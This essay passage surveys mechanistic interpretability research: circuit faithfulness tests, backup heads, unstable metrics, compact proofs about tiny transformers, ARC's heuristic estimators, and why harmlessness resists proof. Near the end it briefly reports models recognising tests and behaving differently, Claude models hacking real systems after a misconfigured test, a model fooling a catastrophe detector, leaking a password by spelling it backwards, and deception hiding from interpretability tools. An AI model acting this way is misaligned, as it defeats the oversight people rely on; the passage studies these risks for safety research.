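*Completeness* requires the circuit to include everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two copies of a mechanism, and either is enough to do the task. A circuit with only one copy is faithful. But if you switch off that copy in both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model still works. So removing any set of the circuit's parts from both the circuit and the model should leave them with similar scores.

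Researchers can't try every set, since even 26 heads form about 67 million sets. The circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups of heads, but it failed the hardest version of the test, in which they searched for the most damaging sets. When they removed one of these sets, the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, almost the model's entire original gap.

A circuit meets *minimality* if, for each part, researchers can find a set of other parts to remove first so that removing that part then changes the score. Every part passed, though removing some of them changed the score by only about 1% of the original gap.

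Faithfulness is not enough to show that a circuit is complete. A smaller version of the circuit came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit did, but removing parts at random soon showed that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit finds the right name by ruling out the one that appears twice, so repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence about Mary in the middle, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the circuit describes something real in the model, although they concede that someone could have found these sentences without it.

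### Parts that take over from one another

In the last step of the circuit, heads called "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to stop working when they switched off all of these heads at once, but its score fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying. The researchers added the eight most influential of these other heads to the circuit as "backup name movers".

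They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so it learns not to depend on any one of them. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between attention layers in language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Compensation makes removal experiments harder to interpret. If switching off a head changes little, the head may do nothing for the task, or another head may have replaced it. A backup head also behaves differently depending on whether the main heads are working, so a description based on normal operation would be wrong once someone edits or removes those heads. Researchers discovered GPT-2's backup heads by accident, whereas the engineers of Ariane 5 knew which unit was the backup because they had put it there.

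### Scores that depend on the test

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) checked how much the circuit's score of 87% depended on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Other reasonable methods could give a score above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did, or below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

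Switching off individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score. Replacing an activation with one from another sentence, instead of an average, tended to lower it. Even the order of the arithmetic mattered, as two invented sentences show:

| | Model's gap | Circuit's gap | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Sentence 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 137.5% |

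The circuit scores 100% if you average the gaps first, but 137.5% if you calculate each sentence's share first and then average the shares. On a few real sentences, the share reached tens of thousands of percent.

Later work attributes some of these extremes to the measure. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that very poor scores on single examples typically come from how the measure interacts with the spread of importance among the connections, rather than from important connections missing from the circuit. In one example, the measured error was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections but rose to around 80 when the researchers added connections, which should have reduced it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimated how much a circuit's score can change just from testing it on a different sample of prompts. The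 median change was 5.6 percentage points, but it was about 122 in one case where calculating the score meant dividing by a number close to zero.

Better arithmetic would not remove all of the disagreement, because different tests can measure different things. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from specified programs, so the right answer was known. One program calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections supplies only each character's position, which is the same for every text. Setting this connection to zero destroys that information, which makes the connection seem essential, but replacing its activation with one from another text changes nothing, which makes it seem irrelevant.

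Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on these transformers because they used one kind of replacement, while the supposedly correct circuit was based on the other. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind for both, all three methods found exactly the right circuit. A circuit's score, much like a proof and its specification, is therefore meaningful only together with the test used.

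Automatic searches can also find different circuits when researchers repeat them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures this by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. If each has ten connections and they share eight, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 for its own method, from 40 runs on each of 100 image categories. That is a clear gain in repeatability, but a method can still make the same mistake every time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier evidence that even circuits that share many parts may not be equally faithful.

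### Many explanations for one network

Even a perfect score may not identify a single explanation. Suppose a network computes XOR, which means it outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. It could check whether at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. Or it could check for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and output 1 if it finds either. The two methods use different steps but always give the same output.

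Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with only six hidden neurons to compute XOR, so that they could try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations as a set of logical steps, all consistent with the neurons' activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also looked for places where the network might be carrying out either of two candidate algorithms, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

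Larger networks had more circuit interpretations. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because more of the network was in use, but the reduction levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed the test.

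These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different. They also discuss whether the ambiguity matters, since several explanations may work equally well if people only need to predict or control the network. For XOR, all the explanations predict the same outputs for the four possible inputs. But they can give different predictions about what will happen if someone changes a neuron, and in a larger network their predictions might also differ for inputs that nobody has tried.

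### Mappings that do the computing themselves

Researchers can check the steps of an explanation as well as its answers. Take a network that sees four shapes and decides whether the first two match each other in the same way as the last two:

| Shapes | First pair | Last pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| circle, circle, square, star | same | different | no |
| circle, star, square, square | different | same | no |

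The hypothesis is that the network judges each pair separately and then compares the judgements. To test it, a researcher runs the network on the first example, but replaces the activations that supposedly hold the judgement of the last pair with those from the second example, where that judgement is "same". Both judgements should now be "same", and the answer should change to "yes". *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

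A judgement may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first use a mapping to find it. Usually they allow only linear mappings, which can do little more than rotate the list of activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this limit, and under certain assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it, with perfect accuracy. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, that each layer can still lead to any output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps.

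If the mapping between a network and an algorithm can be arbitrarily complex, it can act as a huge lookup table. When every input produces a different pattern of activity, the mapping can identify the input from its pattern, look up what the algorithm would do, and substitute a pattern that leads to the required answer. The mapping is then doing the computing, so the test provides no information about the network.

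Sutter and colleagues showed that a computer can learn such mappings in practice. On the task with Mary and John, the mappings reached 100% accuracy even for language models whose weights were still random and which couldn't do the task at all. The accuracy of linear mappings instead rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training and was nearly perfect only at the end.

However, when Sutter and colleagues trained the complicated mappings on one set of names and tested them on another, the accuracy was low. They describe the perfect mappings in their theorem as a form of extreme overfitting, which means fitting the known examples without learning anything that applies to new ones.

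Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build their reply on this point. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some mapping exists, but deny that such a mapping always explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should let us predict what happens in new cases. If a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by judging each pair and comparing the judgements, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows. We can't learn whether that is true from a mapping that has only memorised faces. They also cite experiments in which steps found with linear mappings helped predict how well a language model would do on altered versions of a task.

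Testing on new inputs is therefore a better safeguard than a high score, and both papers support it. Allowing only linear mappings is less reliable than it first seemed. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear mappings can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the step that researchers were looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even if the network and the algorithm agree under every matching intervention, this doesn't show where in the network each step takes place.

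### Explanations of larger models

Most of these studies concern toy networks or one narrow task. In March 2025 Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs* and applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model in public use. An attribution graph traces how a model produces its next token for a single prompt. To build one, researchers replace some of the model's neurons with a trained substitute made of features that are easier to interpret, then calculate how strongly each active feature influences the others and the answer.

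When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They then replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". For 36 + 59, one path in Claude estimated the total while another worked out that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and together they gave 95. An adder instead passes carries from column to column.

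The substitute does not match the model exactly. Anthropic's graphs include *error nodes* that make up the difference in each layer, which stops the errors from accumulating, but nobody has interpreted what the error nodes contain. The graphs also treat as fixed which earlier words each attention head draws information from, so they can't explain a behaviour that depends mainly on how those words are selected.

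Anthropic said that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that even these successes captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Researchers chose the prompts, so that fraction doesn't show how often the method would work on ordinary ones. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so the graph for Dallas doesn't establish that Claude takes the same steps for Chicago.

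OpenAI tried to make the network easier to read. In November 2025 it described small transformers that it had trained on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each simple task they tested, the researchers then removed every part of the model that wasn't needed. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

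One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the result to the end. A person can follow every step, so this understanding is much closer to an engineer's understanding of an adder.

OpenAI estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and it had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The method also mainly explains models built for the purpose, not the ones people already use.

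### What a chip designer has that researchers lack

The one-bit adder's specification is a single equation that covers all eight possible inputs, whereas the best description of a name mover is that it attends to names and copies them. Wang and colleagues checked this description by calculating what each of these heads would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is strong evidence about what the head tends to do with names, but it doesn't show what the head does in a text without names, or how often the head can fail before something else goes wrong.

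A description of a part in one task may also not hold in another. Researchers knew that induction heads continue repeated text, as in the "Ripple adders" example. In the circuit for Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found induction heads that instead signal where the repeated name first appeared.

Each unit of a chip has a name and a known relation between its inputs and outputs, but researchers still disagree about where a neural network's parts begin and end. An explanation based on attention heads may not translate neatly into one based on neurons or features.

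Without a specification, nobody can say whether a head is faulty, even if the backup name movers copy the wrong name. Researchers can write a specification afterwards and test the head against it, much as Intel's engineers did for internal operations that lacked precise documentation. But Intel's engineers were describing operations that their colleagues had designed for a purpose, whereas researchers have to infer a head's purpose from the same behaviour they want to check.

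## Proofs about neural networks built from their mechanisms

Researchers can get around the missing specification by training a network on a task they can define exactly. If they understand how the network does the task, they should be able to prove how often it succeeds without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to do this.

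The researchers trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head and no neurons. On average, they answer 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs correctly.

The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. With the input 12, 50, 7, 31, almost all the attention goes to 50. With 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets only about 53% and the three 49s share the rest, which makes inputs like this harder.

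### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Every theorem in the study has the same form:

share of all inputs that the network answers correctly ≥ b

To prove that a network's accuracy is at least b, Gross and colleagues write a program that calculates b from the network's weights, and give a general argument that the program never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. A program that always returns 0 would also never overestimate accuracy, but its bound would be useless. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They devise 102 strategies that balance this length against the strength of the bound.

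The *brute-force* proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. It requires no understanding of the mechanism and gives the exact accuracy, but every extra number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64.

The *cubic* proof requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This is enough because an attention head takes a weighted average, which is most extreme when the weight falls on extreme values. If the network gets 12, 50, 12, 31 and 7, 50, 7, 31 right, along with a few similar inputs, it must also get 12, 50, 7, 31 right. The order of the numbers barely affects the mechanism, so the program uses the worst case for order instead of trying every order. When a check fails, the program counts the whole group of inputs as wrong, even if the network gets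 many of them right.

The other 100 strategies are *sub-cubic*. They never process three numbers at once, so they must find the worst case for different parts of the calculation separately, and those worst cases may be unable to occur together. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The two always cancel. But if you find the lowest value of each part separately, you use y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, and conclude that the score could fall by 10. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average effect of one part into the other before looking for the worst cases. That raises the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

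The most compact proofs also use the fact that one pattern, the size of the number, dominates the attention scores. This pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next. The program calculates its effect exactly and bounds the effect of everything else.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
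| Cubic | Attention averages its inputs, and order barely matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Small numbers get little attention, so they can share a worst case | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, one dominant pattern | Attention depends mainly on size | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | The same pattern in each matrix | 2 million | 28.3% |

The last three require about the same amount of compute for networks this small, but the differences would matter for larger networks because the compute they require grows at different rates.

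Shorter proofs therefore need more understanding and usually give weaker bounds. The bounds also depend on the quality of that understanding. Among proofs of the same length that relied on the dominant pattern, the bounds were generally tighter for networks that followed the pattern more closely.

The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%, which leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the average network might be wrong. It is actually wrong on about 13,000. But the proof also works for networks that read 20 numbers, where brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computing as training GPT-3. For these networks, the cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. The average accuracy estimated from samples was about 99.5%.

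These guarantees are for networks that calculate with exact real numbers. Gross and colleagues leave the effects of rounding to future work.

### Noise that nobody can prove harmless

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, which are tables of weights. After Gross and colleagues removed the dominant patterns from each matrix, the remaining numbers looked like random noise. These numbers had little effect on the scores, but this was difficult to prove without a lot of computation.

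An invented example shows why. Suppose every number in the four matrices is either 0.1 or −0.1, and each matrix connects to the next through 32 rows or columns, as in these networks. Each entry in the result is a sum of many small products. If the signs are random, most of the products cancel. If all you know is the size of the numbers, you have to allow for every product having the same sign:

| Matrices multiplied | Products in each sum | Typical total | Largest possible total |
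|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 0.057 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.032 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 0.018 | 3.28 |

With four matrices, the worst case is about 180 times the typical total. It could happen, since every number might be 0.1. You could rule it out by multiplying the matrices, but the short proof is short because it avoids that multiplication.

Gross and colleagues calculated how much the noise in one of the real networks could change the difference between two numbers' attention scores. For comparison, raising a number by 1 typically raises its attention score by about 7.

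| Method | Limit on the effect of the noise |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Compare differences within rows, after removing more of the leading patterns | 5.67 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a list of numbers | 43 |
| Compare differences within rows, using each matrix only once | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

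The true effect is about a quarter of the difference between neighbouring numbers, so it rarely matters. But a limit of 97 is large enough to cover 14 of those differences, so the proof can't rule out that the head attends to 36 as much as to 50, even though it never does.

Gross and colleagues treat a weak bound as a sign that the explanation is incomplete. But they suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why small errors fail to add up. If so, people could understand every part of a network that has a pattern and still be unable to prove much about the whole network, because the proof would also have to cover the parts with no pattern.

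### Modular addition and permutations

Two later studies extended the method to networks with neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons that adds two numbers between 0 and 58 and gives the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had worked out the neurons' inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons did the calculation.

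Yip and colleagues found that the neurons estimate the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle, and the network adds up their areas. The proof uses the fact that the curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so the curve's height can differ from the rectangle's by at most 0.02 at a distance of 0.01 from the point where the neuron measures it. Adding up these possible differences takes one quick pass through the neurons and gives a limit on the error that holds for every pair of numbers.

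The proved limits on the error were 48% to 70% of the average area, depending on the group of neurons, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. Some rectangles are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to account for this in the proof. Their proof also covers only the error in one stage of the network, not the accuracy of its final answers.

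Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proof to settle a disagreement between two earlier papers about how a type of neural network works. The main networks they studied had one hidden layer and learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

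Wu and colleagues built an idealised network from their explanation of the real one, then calculated a limit on how far the two could differ. If the right answer leads by 3 points in the idealised network, and no score differs by more than 1 point between the two networks, the right answer must lead by at least 1 point in the real one. The program measures the difference from the real weights, so the method's bound holds even if the explanation is mistaken, though it may then be useless.

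The method proved that 45% of the trained networks were at least 95% accurate, and it ran three times as fast as brute force. Neither earlier explanation was enough on its own to produce a useful bound, which is good evidence that the new explanation captures more of the mechanism. But 120 rearrangements give only 14,400 pairs, so anyone who just wanted to know the accuracy could have checked every pair.

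### Circuits with guarantees

Informal tests check whether a circuit matches the network on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan's *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead proves that the two match on every input within a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph.

Researchers place the circuit and the full network side by side and feed both the same image. A verifier, the kind of program used to prove classifiers robust, then checks whether any image in a given region could make their outputs differ by more than a set amount. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove that the outputs stay within that limit.

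For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search but tested each removal only on sampled images. They then checked how often the resulting circuits matched the network throughout the region:

| Images | Circuits from sampling that matched throughout | Time with sampling | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
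| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

All the circuits from the search with proof matched throughout, and they were only slightly larger. For the photographs, they had 19 filters on average instead of 16. (A filter is a part that looks for one visual pattern across the image.)

Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit can contain unnecessary parts even if removing any single part would break it. Suppose a network should output the bit B, and a circuit computes B XOR A XOR A. The circuit is correct because the two As cancel. Removing one A makes the output wrong whenever A is 1, but removing both leaves it correct. A search that removes one part at a time would therefore stop before finding the smaller circuit. The researchers prove that this can't happen if a circuit that matches the network always still matches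 after parts are added, and they identify conditions that guarantee this property.

Their guarantee is that the circuit matches the network, so it would still hold if both mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign. It also covers only images close to the chosen ones. They acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle the most advanced models.

### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, is looking for an alternative to worst-case proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) introduced the idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They expect formal proof to be impossible for some questions about modern machine learning, and they propose treating quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For the four matrices of random signs, this method estimates each total as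 0, with a typical error of 0.018, compared with a worst case of 3.28.

A *heuristic estimator* is a program that makes such estimates. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes it as a generalisation of a proof checker. An estimator takes a quantity and a list of arguments, rather than a statement and a proposed proof, and uses the arguments to give its best estimate of the quantity. A new argument can change that estimate, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever anyone discovers later.

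ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of what this could offer. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. You could estimate this by measuring each condition separately, which would take about 3 million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the real chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. The estimator would need an argument that accounts for the connection.

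ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, as long as a program could use it to make good estimates. This differs from most interpretability research, which aims for results that people can understand.

So far the method works best on untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports results for networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The task was to estimate a network's average output without running it. In some cases, ARC's method matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate the probability of events too rare to find by sampling.

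The presumption of independence suits networks with random weights, but training creates connections that violate it. ARC says its algorithm would need to be adapted to track these connections. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about earlier work, Jacob Hilton of ARC reports that methods that use a model's internals estimate the probability of rare outputs better than simple sampling does. The team has since moved to simpler networks with random weights to develop the theory.

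Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every behaviour of a network has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding the explanation will be about as easy as training the network. He says that anyone can currently measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

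### Why nobody has proved that a model is harmless

The largest networks in these studies are tiny compared with the models people use:

| Method | Largest network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compact proofs | One layer, one attention head, 20 input numbers | Minimum accuracy |
| Proof for modular addition | One layer, 512 neurons | Maximum error in one stage |
| Proof for rearrangements | One hidden layer, rearrangements of five objects | Minimum accuracy |
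| Circuits with guarantees | Small image classifiers | Match between circuit and network near chosen images |
| Heuristic estimates | Four hidden layers of 256 neurons, untrained | Estimated average output, without a guarantee |

Size is only one obstacle. Gross and colleagues point out that their form of theorem can cover any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. In general, it is:

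average score over a chosen set of inputs ≥ b

For the task of finding the largest of four numbers, the set is every possible input, and the score is 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other. To prove in this way that a chatbot is harmless, someone would have to define both the set of inputs and the score.

The set of all possible texts is easy to define but not very useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A model's average performance on these would reveal little about how it handles the requests people actually send, and nobody knows in advance what those will be. An average can also hide rare disasters. A proof that 99.9999% of answers are harmless would still allow 1,000 harmful ones in every billion.

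The score is harder to define, because whether an answer is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do with it. A list of the doses at which common medicines become dangerous helps a nurse, but could also help a poisoner. The network's input may be the same in both cases, so no formula based only on the input and output can distinguish them.

ARC proposes as a substitute a "catastrophe detector" made from other AI models that examine each output and label it catastrophic or not. Because the detector is a program, how often it will flag an output is precisely defined. But ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. A correct proof that the detector never flags an output would then not rule out catastrophe, because the specification itself would be wrong.

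People can specify some narrower rules exactly, for example that a model must never output a particular password. A model could obey that rule and still give the password away by spelling it backwards.

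## Whether the engineering record is evidence about interpretability

Nobody has proved that a large language model is harmless, and the failures of chips and software suggest that knowing its parts would not be enough. But people designed those machines, whereas training produced the network, so it is worth setting the argument out step by step:

1. Some engineered systems failed although people understood their parts or had proved them correct.
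2. The causes lay in the specification, the trusted base, the mathematical model or the way the parts were combined.
3. Neural networks have counterparts of all four.
4. People understand a network's parts less well than engineers understand a chip's.

Therefore, understanding the parts cannot by itself guarantee how a model will behave.

The miswired adder is the simplest illustration. The words "by itself" matter because the conclusion leaves open that understanding the parts could still help a lot.

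### How many of the failures count

The Pentium divider doesn't support the first premise, because it contained a mistake and hadn't been proved correct. There is no known proof in the Ariane 5, Mars Polar Lander and AWS address system cases either, although engineers knew a lot about the parts involved in those failures.

The failures in systems with real proofs are less dramatic, but they are enough to establish the premise that some verified systems still failed. Researchers had proved the WPA2 handshake secure in a model that did not specify when a device installs its key. Intel had verified the operation that mishandled negative infinity. Three distributed systems with proofs had 16 bugs between them.

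These cases don't show how often verified systems fail, because failures attract more attention than successes. Suppose engineers verify 1,000 components and 10 of them later play a part in a failure. If every failure gets an article but only one in 99 successes does, a reader will find ten articles of each kind. The reader may conclude that half of verified components play a part in failures, when the true figure is 1%.

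Comparisons that start from the components avoid this problem, and they favour proof. Csmith tested eleven compilers on the same kinds of program and found no wrong translations in the part of CompCert that proofs covered. In the first manufactured Core i7 chips, the verified cluster had fewer bugs than any other cluster.

If proofs of the parts made machines more reliable, understanding a network's parts may make the network more reliable too. Given the fourth premise, though, researchers can't expect an equal benefit, because a proof about an adder covers every input, whereas the evidence about a name mover comes from particular sentences.

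### Counterparts in a neural network

| In chips and software | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Specification | A standard of behaviour such as "harmless", which nobody has defined exactly |
| Trusted base | The servers, the code that picks tokens, and the tools researchers use to read activations |
| Mathematical model | A network that calculates without rounding, or a simplified substitute for the network |
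| Composition | Combining explanations of separate layers, or connecting models to tools and to one another |

The analogy is weakest for specifications, because most AI developers have nothing as definite as even the wrong specifications at Intel. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't usually make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

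Failures caused by false assumptions about the environment have a much closer parallel in AI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during tests of hacking ability. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had configured the test wrongly and Claude did have access. Someone who understood the weights perfectly might have predicted what Claude would do after reading those instructions, but could not have learned from the weights that the instructions were false. Similarly, engineers could not have learned Ariane 5's new trajectory from the code of its guidance unit.

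A defender of interpretability can object that neural networks are easier to observe and experiment on than most machines. *The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that whoever has the computer can see every simulated neuron, every connection, and which neurons become active during an answer. Researchers can also save a network's state, change one number and run it again. By contrast, the investigators of Mars Polar Lander's loss had no data from the descent.

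This is an advantage for finding out what went wrong. It helps less with prediction, because a replay covers only the input replayed. Jonas and Kording had the same complete access to the 6502 processor, but their methods did not reveal how it works. An exact replay also requires doing the same arithmetic in the same order, which servers don't always do.

Even complete records are useful only if people search them well. Anthropic's first search for the hacking incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and the company found the fourth incident only in August, while preparing material for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass picked out. That search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

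The comparison with chips can mislead in two other ways. Networks tolerate some damage that would stop a chip, and can often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove whole layers, so a small mistake about one attention head may matter less than a wrong entry in a divider's table. But a language model can recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, whereas the Pentium divided the same way in Intel's laboratory as in Nicely's office. Good test results for a model may therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

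### The case against studying the smallest parts

Some critics think researchers should not expect to understand a large network through its parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare a network to the weather. Meteorologists study larger patterns rather than individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend the same for AI.

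They also argue that an advanced model is too large to summarize completely. Its weights fill terabytes, and a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, people could presumably have built a far simpler model. A summary has to omit something, and it will tend to omit rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

The point about rare cases fits the Pentium well, since anyone who ignored exceptions would have concluded that its divider was correct. The argument from size is weaker, because people may need to explain only one property of a network. For example, Gordon's invariant fits on one line and covers adders of any width. Nobody knows whether the properties people care about in language models have explanations that short, and the patternless numbers that weakened Gross and colleagues' proofs are a reason to doubt it.

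Some critics go further and suggest that large networks are *computationally irreducible*, which means that nobody can find out what they will do faster than by running them. Even if they are, some of their properties could be easy to prove. The rule in the Collatz conjecture is to halve a number if it is even, and to triple it and add one if it is odd. This takes 10 steps to get from 26 to 1, but 111 steps from 27. Yet it is easy to see that the rule never turns a positive number into a negative one, because both operations keep positive numbers positive.

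Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record, and wrote in May 2025 that more than a decade of work had brought almost no return. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. One neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear theme, but the theme disappeared when researchers tried a different collection of sentences. A DeepMind team spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, but the parts they identified explained less when the format of the task changed slightly.

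Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress them. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to manipulate. So they accept looking inside a network but object to explaining it from its smallest parts upwards.

### Uses that do not need a guarantee

The argument's conclusion matters less to interpretability researchers if they are not aiming for a guarantee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closest to promising one in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that people can neither confirm nor rule out dangers such as deception while they can't see how a model reaches its answers. He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI within five to ten years, but thought extremely capable systems might arrive by 2026 or 2027, so he wanted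 many more researchers to work on the problem immediately.

Even if interpretability met Amodei's 2027 target of reliably detecting most problems, some would go undetected. He cited an exercise as evidence of progress, in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. But those teams knew the model had a fault, whereas people who examine a new model don't know whether it has one.

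A month later Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was less hopeful in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He expected neither interpretability nor tests of a model's behaviour to be highly reliable. The tools leave part of a network's activity unexplained, and deception could be in that part, so failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. He still thought interpretability research was worthwhile as one of several layers of defence.

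Another layer adds less if it misses the same things as the others. Suppose one monitor reads a model's written reasoning, another reads its activations, and each misses one dangerous action in five. Both will miss one in 25 if their mistakes are independent, but one in five if they always miss the same actions.

The same outlook lies behind the more practical research programme that Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced for Google DeepMind's team. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity in terms of a small number of features, had earlier disappointed by doing worse than a simple baseline at recognising harmful requests.

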